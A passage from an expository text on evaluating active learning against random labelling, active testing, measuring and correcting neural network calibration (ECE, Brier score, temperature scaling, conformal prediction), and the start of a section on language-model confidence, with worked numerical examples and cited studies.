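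More recent results are consistent with pretrained features helping. In Hu and Mussmann's comparison, which included several datasets without a deliberate shortcut, least confidence was best or tied for best 71% of the time, compared with 36% for random labelling. But the features have to suit the task. On the wildlife pictures, two networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet beat random labelling, but one pretrained on a smaller version did not. On images of tumour tissue and satellite photographs, which look very different from ImageNet, even a network with the larger pretraining performed the same as random labelling or worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that such fields may need specialised pretrained models before active learning can help.

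## How to test whether selection beats random labelling

A test of active learning compares two learning curves, which plot a model's accuracy against its number of labels, one for examples the learner chose to label and one for examples chosen at random. Training settings such as the learning rate can shift a curve more than selection does, so researchers with different training recipes have reached opposite conclusions about the same acquisition scores.

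### Fixing the settings in advance

Researchers usually run the comparison on a fully labelled dataset. They hide the labels and reveal only those for the examples the learner selects, so they can test another acquisition score or batch size without labelling anything new. Someone with an unlabelled pool can't do this, because each variant would select different examples to label. Trying four variants with 1,000 labels each could take 4,000 labels, and a model trained on 4,000 randomly chosen examples might well have been better than any of the four.

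*Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (Lüth, Bungert and colleagues, 2023) calls this the validation paradox and lists five pitfalls in published tests: too few kinds of data, a single starting budget, a single batch size, a badly configured classifier, and no comparison with other ways of using unlabelled data.

Because of the paradox, a fair test requires researchers to settle every choice on one group of datasets and then run the method unchanged on others. Lüth and colleagues developed their settings on three versions of CIFAR and held back two datasets, one of skin lesions and one of vehicles in traffic. On the traffic images, two combinations did worse than random labelling: entropy with a network trained from scratch, and BALD with a pretrained one. Results on the development datasets had not suggested that this would happen. BADGE was the only method that never did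 worse than random labelling in their tests.

A single setting can determine whether a selection method beats random labelling. Ren, Lahrichi and colleagues (2023) tested 11 methods on eight regression problems, such as predicting the position of a robot arm, in *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?* They varied only the number of candidates, from 80 to 2,560, that the learner scored before choosing each batch of 40, and ran each combination five times. Eight of the 11 methods did worse than random labelling at some settings, and no method had one setting that was best on every problem.

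The three methods that never did worse than random labelling all reward distance between the queried points. With more candidates, a method that selects only by uncertainty finds more points near the same peak, so its 40 queries become more alike. A method that selects for distance can instead spread its queries further. However, these problems had at most 14 input variables, and distance between photographs is harder to measure usefully.

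### Giving random labelling an equal chance

The curves for selection and random labelling need the same network, pretraining and tuning. Lüth and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the strength of data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of each picture. They did this once, using the labels available before the first query.

Without pretraining, a tuned network reached about 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 200 training labels, while an earlier study needed 1,000. Tuning therefore had the same effect as a fivefold increase in training labels, which is more than most acquisition scores achieve. But the tuned network also used 250 validation labels, and counting those reduces the advantage to about twofold.

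With this tuning, the random baseline beat the published results of several recent active learning methods. A researcher who tunes the active learner and leaves the baseline at its default settings could easily mistake the effect of tuning for the effect of selection.

Augmentation can have a similar effect. In *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019) first trained networks on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, and the best active method beat random labelling by 3.2%. With augmentation, every method improved greatly and the active methods finished within 0.4% of one another.

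They also compared active learning with semi-supervised training. The semi-supervised network was nearly as accurate with 5,000 random labels as ordinary networks were with 20,000 chosen ones. Lüth and colleagues later found that this advantage did not carry over to their more realistic datasets. Semi-supervised training also took about 80 times as long as ordinary training, although they acknowledge that their small network and shortened schedule may have limited its accuracy. Self-supervised pretraining helped in all their experiments and made training faster, so it is the more practical addition to both curves. It also reduced the gain from selection, so a test without pretraining will probably overstate the gain for a builder who has a pretrained network.

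### Varying the data, budget and batch size

Lüth and colleagues tested most datasets with starting sets of 5, 25 and 100 labels per class, and batches of the same sizes. Mittal and colleagues had found no method that consistently beat random labelling at small budgets on CIFAR-10 when the learner received 250 labels at a time. Lüth and colleagues saw far fewer of these failures with tuned networks and smaller batches.

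The evidence on batch size is mixed. In one of their experiments, smaller batches raised BALD from below the random baseline to level with it. But Gashi, Deng and Elezi (2024), in *Deep Active Learning*, got lower accuracy from smaller batches when they queried by entropy on CIFAR-10. At 3,000 labels, accuracy was 72.8% with batches of 500 and 76.1% with batches of 1,000. Without a general rule to rely on, a builder is better off with a method that works across several batch sizes.

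Balanced datasets such as CIFAR-10 can hide the main benefit of selection, which is finding examples of rare classes. If a class makes up 1% of the pool, 100 random labels have a 37% chance of missing it entirely. Lüth and colleagues found that selection gave larger and more consistent gains on imbalanced data, even with small starting sets. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. This suits a skin clinic, where a rare cancer matters more than its frequency suggests. If every error matters equally, finding the rare classes raises the score much less.

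Real pools also contain near-copies, such as neighbouring frames of a video. Gashi and colleagues imitated this by including every CIFAR-10 picture five times. At 5,000 labels, random labelling reached 81.0%, while querying the highest entropies reached 55.8%, because the learner kept choosing copies of the same pictures. When the learner first drew 10,000 candidates at random and then chose among them by entropy, it reached 82.8%. Few pictures had more than one copy in such a draw, so this step removed most of the duplication.

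### Turning two curves into labels saved

The number of labels saved at a given budget is that budget minus the number of labels at which the active curve first reaches the random baseline's accuracy. If that accuracy falls between two measured points on the active curve, linear interpolation gives a reasonable estimate of the label count.

The detailed results from Gashi and colleagues allow this calculation for entropy. They added 1,000 labels per round and averaged five runs.

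| Dataset | Random labels | Accuracy | Labels needed with entropy | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 81.1% | 3,940 | 1,060 (21%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 87.6% | 6,810 | 3,190 (32%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 91.9% | 11,340 | 8,660 (43%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 5,000 | 37.0% | 5,280 | −280 (−6%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 55.1% | 9,790 | 210 (2%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 66.7% | 16,820 | 3,180 (16%) |

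The same score on similar images can save nearly half the labels or require a few hundred extra, depending on the number of classes and the labelling budget. Someone who stopped testing at 5,000 labels on CIFAR-100 would have concluded that selection does worse than random labelling.

Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. Networks trained on identical labels differ because of their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. On CIFAR-10, the entropy runs averaged 1.0 point less than the random labelling runs at 1,000 labels, when both had the same labels and the learner had not yet made any queries. Entropy's lead at 2,000 labels was only 1.4 points.

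If each method has *n* runs with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/*n*).

For CIFAR-100 at 10,000 labels, the standard deviations are 0.8 and 0.7 points, which gives a standard error of 0.48 points. The active curve rises by 2.8 points per 1,000 labels at that point, so the error is equivalent to about 170 labels. A saving of 210 labels could easily be due to chance. For CIFAR-10 at 20,000 labels, the same calculation gives an error of about 350 labels, much smaller than the saving of 8,660. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and most published comparisons have only three to five.

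Many studies instead report the area under the learning curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over the whole run. *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 methods on ten datasets, with three runs each. On CIFAR-10, least confidence had an area of 0.815 and a final accuracy of 87.9%, against 0.797 and 86.8% for random labelling. On TinyImageNet, a harder image dataset, least confidence had a smaller area than random labelling, 0.242 against 0.258. Across the standard image datasets, uncertainty scores generally gained one to three points in area, and no score was significantly better than the others.

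The area under a learning curve can't be converted directly into a number of labels saved, because one extra point of accuracy may be worth dozens of labels where the curve is steep and thousands where it is nearly flat. A report should therefore include the full curves and the variation between runs.

### A stronger random baseline in medical scans

Plain random labelling can be a poor baseline when most of the data is of little use for training. In medical segmentation, an expert outlines organs or tumours in a three-dimensional scan, most of which is background. *nnActive* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2025) tested five acquisition methods on four collections of scans, with three labelling budgets, four seeds and more than 7,500 training runs. The learner requested labels for small blocks rather than whole scans.

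All five acquisition methods generally beat plain random labelling. The researchers then tried a baseline in which two-thirds of the blocks were likely to contain a randomly chosen organ or its border, and the rest were chosen at random. None of the methods reliably beat this baseline. Predictive entropy, the most successful, won slightly more of the statistical comparisons than it lost.

In a real project, this baseline requires a person to look through the scan to find an organ, whereas a simulation can use the hidden labels to place a block on one. Finding the organ usually takes much less effort than outlining it, so the baseline is still worth trying first.

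The results also varied with the anatomy. On scans of kidney tumours, the improved baseline sampled too few kinds of background and produced many false positives. The active methods did better because they selected those confusing areas. On scans with 15 abdominal organs, the active methods concentrated on some classes and neglected others, and their models sometimes missed small organs such as the adrenal glands completely. The improved baseline avoided this problem by choosing organs at random.

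Counting blocks also misses part of the labelling effort. Entropy tended to select blocks full of organs, which take much longer to outline than empty ones. Lüth and colleagues therefore also measured how quickly accuracy rose with the amount of organ tissue the expert had to mark. By this measure, entropy was the least efficient method overall and plain random labelling was among the better ones. Tissue volume is only a rough substitute for working time, so a project should record the hours its labellers spend.

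### Choosing preferences for language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In the online version, the current model generates the pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing which pairs to label would improve the result, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several automated judges, including models from the GPT-5 family.

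Selection did not consistently increase how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. Each round of querying and training also took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from the current model are already informative enough for a random sample to work well.

Active selection did have one benefit. When Gemma-2B was trained to be harmless using a safety-specific judge, random selection lowered its scores on standard ability tests by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs. Some of the random runs had evidently collapsed. With active selection, the average change was 0.06 points, with a standard deviation of 0.36. The difference was much smaller for the stronger models.

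The study tests only one, unusual selection rule. The rule first chooses prompts on which the model's answers are uncertain, then chooses the pairs with the largest difference in the model's own implied reward. Those are the pairs whose preferred answer the model can already predict most confidently. The model would learn a lot from a label if that prediction were wrong, but a score such as BALD would often rank these pairs low. The result is therefore weak evidence against other ways of selecting preferences.

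*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports a more favourable result. A process reward model grades each step of a solution, for example to a mathematics problem, instead of just the final answer. The learner sends only the solutions it is most uncertain about to a larger, more capable reasoning model for labelling. In a test with a fixed pool, it matched or exceeded ordinary training while using half as many labels. Scoring a candidate takes one pass through the learner, whereas labelling it takes a long response from the larger model, so even a moderate reduction in labels can save more compute than the selection uses.

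### Large gains in wildlife recordings

Biologists can leave microphones in a forest or an ocean for months, but an expert must listen to the recordings to identify the animals. McEwen, Kurinchi-Vendhan and colleagues (2026, *BioDCASE*) organised a competition for methods that choose which five-second clips to label. Seven teams submitted ten methods. Each method could request 500 labels from each of four collections, and the organisers averaged the results over five runs. All entrants used the same pretrained audio features and the same small classifier.

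The winning method had an area under the learning curve 26.4% larger than random labelling. The score was mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks clips containing each species or type of call above the others. The gains differed greatly between collections:

| Collection | Average labels per clip | Random labelling | Best entry | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Sierra Nevada | 0.52 | 0.374 | 0.625 | 67% |
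| Birds, Hawai'i | 1.05 | 0.333 | 0.428 | 29% |
| Whales, Antarctica | 2.26 | 0.465 | 0.502 | 8% |
| Birds, Pennsylvania | 2.83 | 0.433 | 0.490 | 13% |

Selection helped most where clips contained the fewest labelled sounds. Many of the Sierra Nevada clips contain no target species, so much of what gets labelled at random is silence or background noise. Four collections are too few to establish a rule, but the medical scans showed a similar problem with plain random labelling.

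The best of ten entries gives an optimistic estimate, since a builder must choose a method before seeing the results. Core-set selection, a baseline supplied by the organisers, is a fairer guide, and its average area was 16% larger than random labelling's. Margin sampling, which uses only uncertainty, gained less than 2%, and two submitted methods did worse than random. The higher-ranked entries combined uncertainty with variety, and the winner gave no weight to uncertainty until its classifier became more confident.

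Entrants could also change the batch size and the number of training passes, so the training recipes were not quite equal. The winner used twice the computation of the baselines, but this difference probably explains little of the gain, because the runner-up scored almost as well with only 10% more than the baselines. A more serious limitation is that clips from the same recording could appear in both the training and test sets, so the results may not hold for microphones in new places.

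### When selection is worth trying

Selection gives larger gains over random labelling when useful examples are so rare in the pool that a random sample misses many of them, the learner's features are good enough to recognise promising candidates, and the method avoids choosing near-copies. Selection adds much less when a random draw already covers the task, as may happen with answers generated by the model being trained, or when a person can easily point out the rare cases.

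Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the price of a label. Saving 210 labels at $0.10 each is worth $21, which would hardly pay for setting up the software. If each label takes $50 of a specialist's time, saving them is worth $10,500. Lüth and colleagues also expect active learning to be worthwhile when labels are expensive and the extra computation and engineering are cheap.

It is usually best to start with a simple method. Gashi and colleagues recommend entropy with some protection against duplicates, but entropy did worse than random labelling in some of Lüth and colleagues' tests, where BADGE was the most reliable method. For a builder who can't compare methods on the task itself, BADGE is the better choice because it had no such failures, provided that the number of classes is not too large for its gradient calculations.

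### Judging progress during a live run

*Have LLMs Made Active Learning Obsolete?* (2025), a survey of researchers and practitioners in natural language processing, found that most users of active learning considered it effective. They also reported problems that a similar survey had found more than a decade earlier, including complicated setup, inadequate tools and difficulty estimating how much money it would save. Users' satisfaction is limited evidence of a saving, because a team that labels its data once doesn't find out how well random labelling would have worked.

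Accuracy on the queried examples can't show how accurate the model is overall. If the learner requests the cases that are hardest for the model, the model may get 55% of each new batch right but 90% of the pool. Its accuracy on new batches may even stay constant as it improves, because the learner keeps selecting cases that are still hard for it.

A random validation set avoids this bias, but it uses labels that could have gone into training. With 100 validation labels and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is larger than the gain from most rounds of labelling. Reducing it to 1 point takes 1,600 labels. Testing successive models on the same examples makes changes in accuracy easier to detect, because the measurements share much of their sampling error.

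Those random labels also allow a rough comparison with the random baseline. A builder with 1,000 of them could train one network on 500 and another on the first 500 labels of the active run, then test both on the other 500 random labels. By then the money for those labels has been spent, but the builder can use the result to decide whether to continue with selection or switch to random labelling.

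### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for choosing which test examples to label. The model stays fixed, and the aim is to estimate its error accurately with as few labels as possible. The tester is more likely to request labels for examples where it expects a large error, then weights each result to correct for the uneven selection.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 test pictures. It is wrong on half of the 100 hard ones and 1% of the 900 easy ones, so its true error is 5.9%. The tester can tell which pictures are hard but doesn't know these error rates. The tester makes 100 draws, each equally likely to come from the hard or the easy group. The ordinary average error across these draws would be about 25.5%, because hard pictures make up half the sample but only a tenth of the test set.

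The correction divides each result by the number of pictures times the probability of drawing that picture:

estimated error = (1/*M*) Σ *L*_m/(*Nq*_m).

Here *M* is the number of draws, *N* is the number of pictures, *L*_m is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and *q*_m is the probability of drawing the picture. Each hard picture has a probability of 0.5/100 and a weight of 0.2. Each easy picture has a probability of 0.5/900 and a weight of 1.8. The expected estimate is

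0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.059,

which is the true error. Its standard error is 1.5 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for 100 random draws. About 41 active draws would therefore be as precise as 100 random ones.

This formula assumes that the tester can draw the same picture twice. If the tester can't, the weights that Farquhar and colleagues derived for biased training sets give the corresponding unbiased estimate.

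The estimate is unbiased only if every picture has some chance of selection, and it may still be unreliable if the tester misjudges which pictures are hard. For example, a model that relies on brightness may confidently mislabel every American tank in sunshine. If the tester uses that confidence to choose pictures, it will rarely select these. Most small samples will then contain none of them and underestimate the error, while an occasional sample will include one with a very large weight and overestimate it. A separate model can help find likely mistakes, and mixing in some uniformly random draws limits how large any weight can become.

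## How to measure and correct a network's confidence

A user who knows that a model gets 5.9% of pictures wrong still can't tell how far to trust any one answer. That requires calibrated probabilities, which deep networks often don't provide. Adjusting one number after training can correct much of the miscalibration, but the correction may not hold if the data changes.

### Reliability diagrams, calibration error and the Brier score

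A reliability diagram groups a model's predictions on held-out labelled examples into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the model is overconfident.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

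ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*n*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. With several labels, researchers compare the whole list of probabilities with a list that has 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. Unlike calibration error, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

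Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It makes 50 at 90% confidence, of which 35 are right, and 50 at 60%, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.10. The Brier score is

(35 × 0.1² + 15 × 0.9² + 30 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6²)/100 = 0.245.

A second forecaster gives the same answers but always states 65%, the overall accuracy. A third corrects the first forecaster's 90% to 70%.

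| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.245 |
| Always 65% | 0 | 0.2275 |
| 70% and 60% | 0 | 0.225 |

The forecaster who always says 65% has no calibration error but, like the learner that answered "50%" to every photograph of a tank, cannot tell one case from another. The Brier score does separate the second forecaster from the third, because it divides into the same two parts as the squared error for a single event:

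Brier score = average squared gap + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy) in each group.

For the first forecaster, these are 0.02 and 0.225. Recalibration can remove the first part but not the second, because changing the values of the two confidence levels can't improve discrimination, which is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination adds little here because the two groups differ by only 10 points in accuracy. A forecaster that assigned 100% confidence to the 65 right answers and 0% to the rest would score 0.

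Calibration error should therefore be reported with a measure of discrimination or accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared two image models, one with 8 percentage points less classification error and the other with a calibration error lower by 0.009. When the models could decline doubtful cases at a fixed penalty, the more accurate one had a lower total penalty for errors and declined cases unless it declined more than 70% of all cases.

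### Faults in binned estimates

Sorting predictions into bins can bias the measured calibration error up or down. Wide bins can lower it by hiding errors that cancel out. Suppose one bin holds 50 predictions at 62% confidence, of which 39 are right, and 50 at 78% confidence, of which 31 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the measured gap is zero, although each group's confidence is off by 16 points.

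Narrow bins have the opposite fault. Each holds few predictions, so its accuracy varies by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model makes ten predictions at 50%, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.12. For ten predictions at 95%, it is 0.06. Chance therefore adds more to the measured calibration error of a less accurate model. Minderer and colleagues found that this could reverse a conclusion. In one family of image networks, calibration error either rose or fell as classification error increased, depending on the number of bins.

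Calibration error can also measure little besides accuracy. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle both pictures and text, found a rank correlation of −0.96 between the two and relied mainly on calibration plots instead.

In *CalArena* (2026), Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues propose judging a correction by how much it improves a proper score, since that also counts any harm to discrimination. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) recalibrated nine models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs. Calibration error fell for all nine on both test collections, so by that measure every correction succeeded, but one model's Brier score, which is a proper score, worsened from 0.180 to 0.190 on the external collection.

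### Temperature scaling

The most common correction divides every score that the network produces by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before applying the softmax function:

*P*_T(*y*|*x*) = exp(*f*_y(*x*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*f*_k(*x*)/*T*), summed over all labels *k*.

If the scores for three labels are 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities to 63%, 23% and 14%. Dividing by a positive number keeps the labels in the same order for each input, so accuracy stays the same. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the scores with this property. They also show that someone who can see only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to add up to 1.

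However, changing the temperature can change the order of the inputs by confidence, and therefore which are queried, but only if there are more than two labels. Suppose there are ten. For one picture, the network gives 70% to one label and 30% to another. For a second picture, it gives 75% to one label and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. Least confidence would query the first picture because its top probability is lower. At a temperature of 2, the top probabilities become 60% and 37%, so least confidence would query the second picture instead.

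The builder chooses *T* by minimising the log loss on a calibration set, which is labelled data held back from training. Searching over one number is easy, but the method fails if the network gets every calibration example right. The log loss then keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, so the fitted network would be certain of everything. This can happen by luck with a small calibration set, and Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping *T* at 1 or above.

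Temperature scaling adjusts every confidence with the same number, so it can't correct every pattern of error. If the first forecaster in the example was choosing between two labels, the best temperature is about 2.44. It lowers 90% to 71%, which is nearly right, but it also lowers the accurate 60% to 54%. The calibration error falls from 0.10 to 0.035 and the Brier score from 0.245 to 0.227. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from stated to corrected confidence, would correct the 90% to exactly 70% and leave the 60% unchanged, though it can fit noise when there are few examples.

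Corrections more flexible than temperature scaling can make calibration much worse. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues tested several in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which replaces temperature scaling's single number with a full matrix of weights, raised the error to 25.5% because it had far too many parameters for the calibration set. Berta and colleagues have since compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. Smooth corrections beat those based on bins, and problems with many labels needed methods designed for them.

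### From overconfidence to underconfidence

A 2005 study found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on tasks with two labels. Guo and colleagues showed that this was no longer true of the larger networks of 2017. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, had a calibration error of 4.9%, less than a third of a 110-layer network's error.

They link the change to greater depth and width and to weaker penalties on large weights. Once a network labels nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by log loss on the test data.

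Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models and found that this apparent trend did not continue as networks grew. Newer designs such as the Vision Transformer were among the most accurate and the best calibrated, even after temperature scaling. Pretraining one older design on up to 300 times as many images had no consistent effect on calibration, so the team suspected that architecture mattered more.

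*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that a later generation of networks was underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but its underconfidence gave it a calibration error of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly, with an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the errors to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, so the newer model was then both more accurate and better calibrated.

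There is little evidence on image classifiers released in 2025 and 2026. The architectures that Hekler and colleagues call current all predate 2025. Since successive generations have erred in different directions, a builder can't assume that a new network is overconfident and has to measure its calibration on the task at hand. Results on web photographs may not carry over to other kinds of images. On four medical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

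### Calibration under distribution shift

A network that is well calibrated on familiar data may be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data. Accuracy usually falls faster than confidence when the data change, so most networks become more overconfident. Minderer and colleagues saw this on ImageNet pictures with added blur, noise and similar damage, although calibration worsened more slowly in the newest designs of the time.

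For a network that starts out underconfident, the same drift can improve calibration. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of test pictures, Hekler and colleagues found that calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. The improvement comes partly from two errors that happen to cancel, and recalibrating on clean pictures removes it. Suppose a model is right on 86% of clean pictures with an average confidence of 77%, and a temperature below 1 raises its confidence to match. On damaged pictures, its accuracy and original confidence might both be 70%, but the same temperature would raise its confidence to about 78%. Hekler and colleagues observed this effect in EVA, another of the newer models, where temperature scaling increased calibration error by 0.034 on the most heavily damaged pictures.

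Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested remedies on 420 models and eight tasks with natural shifts, such as new hospitals, scanners and places. For a single network, it helped if the calibration set also included photographs of textures unrelated to the task, about a tenth as many as the ordinary calibration examples. With these added, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. The textures probably work by raising the fitted temperature, which would also explain why calibration on familiar data often got worse.

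The textures often made the calibration of ensembles worse. The best approach for ensembles was to fit a temperature for each member before averaging. Ensembles of networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models gave the best results overall.

None of this makes a model as well calibrated on unfamiliar data as it is on familiar data. In the retinal study, recalibration reduced one model's calibration error from 0.114 to 0.072 on pictures from the original collection, and from 0.174 to 0.142 on pictures from elsewhere. Even after correction, the error on pictures from elsewhere was higher than the uncorrected error on the original collection.

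### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, the method that outputs a set of labels, has a split version that works with any trained classifier. For sets that contain the true label in 95% of cases, the builder follows four steps:

1. Hold back *n* labelled examples from training.
2. Give each one the score 1 − *P*(true label|*x*), which is high if the network thought the true label unlikely.
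3. Sort the scores and take the *k*th smallest as a threshold, where *k* is 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new example, output every label *y* for which 1 − *P*(*y*|*x*) is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 held-back examples, *k* is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.82, the set contains every label whose probability is at least 18%. A picture whose labels have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% gets a set containing the first two.

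The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with a probability of at least 95%. If the new example is drawn in the same way as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked, and 95 of those places are within the threshold. This holds even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate, although a poor network produces larger sets. A method that listed every possible label would always include the true one but would be useless, so an evaluation has to report set size along with coverage, just as it has to report discrimination along with calibration.

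This argument requires the held-back and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, and so does active learning if the builder uses queried examples for the calibration set, because the learner selected them for being unusual. The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. Coverage varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for sets of 99 examples and about 0.7 for sets of 999.

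Most importantly, the guarantee, like calibration, is an average over all inputs. Suppose a tenth of the photographs show American tanks in sunshine, and the sets contain the true label for only 60% of them. If coverage is 98.9% for the other photographs, overall coverage is still 95%. It could also be 95% if the sets never contained the true label for a subgroup that made up 5% of the data.

A builder can fix this for a known subgroup by computing a separate threshold from that subgroup's calibration examples. At 95% coverage, each subgroup needs at least 19 examples, and many more for a stable result. But a builder who hasn't noticed that the network relies on brightness has no reason to treat American tanks in sunshine as a separate subgroup.

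### Querying where calibration is worst

Miscalibration misdirects queries when it varies from one example to the next. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) demonstrated this on MNIST in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* by multiplying the network's scores by a different random number for each image. This left the predicted labels unchanged but reordered the queue of images to be labeled, and the learner finished less accurate than one using their own method.

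That method, CUSAL, queries the examples with the highest estimated calibration error and uses least confidence to break ties. The pool has no labels, so the learner estimates the error from labelled examples on which the network made similar predictions. With two labels, the estimate for a candidate *x* is based on the gap

|Σ *k*(*x*, *x*_i) *y*_i / Σ *k*(*x*, *x*_i) − *P*(1|*x*)|,

where *y*_i is the label of the labelled example *x*_i, and *k* is larger the more alike the network's predictions for *x* and *x*_i are. In the example of 100 predictions, CUSAL would query cases like those at 90%, where the gap is 0.20, while least confidence would query those at 60%.

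Bui and colleagues compared CUSAL with six other ways of choosing examples, averaging the results over ten runs. The table gives the calibration error and accuracy after the last round.

| Dataset | Random labelling | Least confidence | BADGE | CUSAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.058, 93.2% | 0.033, 95.5% | 0.032, 95.7% | 0.030, 95.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.103, 87.6% | 0.087, 89.5% | 0.088, 89.6% | 0.081, 90.1% |
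| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.200, 77.9% | 0.188, 79.6% | 0.186, 80.3% | 0.165, 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.287, 63.8% | 0.278, 66.1% | 0.270, 67.0% | 0.261, 67.0% |

CUSAL had the lowest calibration error on all four datasets and beat the other query methods on ImageNet. Its gains in accuracy were small. On CIFAR-10 it had no gain over BADGE, which was slightly ahead three-quarters of the way through.

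The estimate that drives the method may also be unreliable. It uses the examples the network has just trained on, and networks are usually more accurate on those than on new ones, so it could miss overconfidence. Bui and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes accurate as labels accumulate, but their bound weakens quickly as the number of classes grows. With ten classes and a narrow definition of "similar" (a bandwidth of 0.1), the bound's main term is about 32,000 divided by the number of labels, ignoring constants. The bound therefore gives little assurance with the small numbers of labels typical of active learning.

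The remaining calibration errors are also large. An error of 0.261 at 67% accuracy would mean an average confidence of about 93% if the network was overconfident throughout. Temperature scaling is the obvious next step. Bui and colleagues tested it with least-confidence sampling, using a fifth of the labels to fit the temperature, and the result was less accurate and worse calibrated than CUSAL. But those labels came from the learner's own queries, so they were a biased sample of the pool, and using them to fit the temperature left fewer for training. A builder who has already set aside a random validation set can fit the temperature on part of it and measure the result on the rest.

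## How to train a language model to state its doubt

An image classifier assigns a probability to every label on a fixed list. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can phrase the same answer in many ways. Developers therefore have to decide what to treat as the model's confidence before they try to calibrate it.

### Four sources of a confidence figure

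The probability a model gave to the tokens of its answer can be used to measure its confidence with no extra computation, although some companies that sell access to models don't reveal it. This probability measures confidence in a particular wording rather than in the claim. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives 50% to "Paris", 30% to "It is Paris" and 20% to "Lyon". Its confidence in Paris is 80%, but no single answer has a probability above 50%.

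Token probabilities are also misleading in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The working usually determines the answer before the model states it, so the answer's tokens look almost certain. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports a calibration error of 0.36 when these probabilities were used as confidence on a question-answering task. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.72. This was better than for any other method tested, so rescaling might have made the probabilities useful on that task. On mathematics the AUROC was 0.52, barely above chance.

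In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues instead showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as the confidence. This takes one short extra pass and depends less on how the model worded the answer. It still requires token probabilities, and a model that answers wrongly because of a gap in its knowledge may rate the wrong answer as true because of the same gap.

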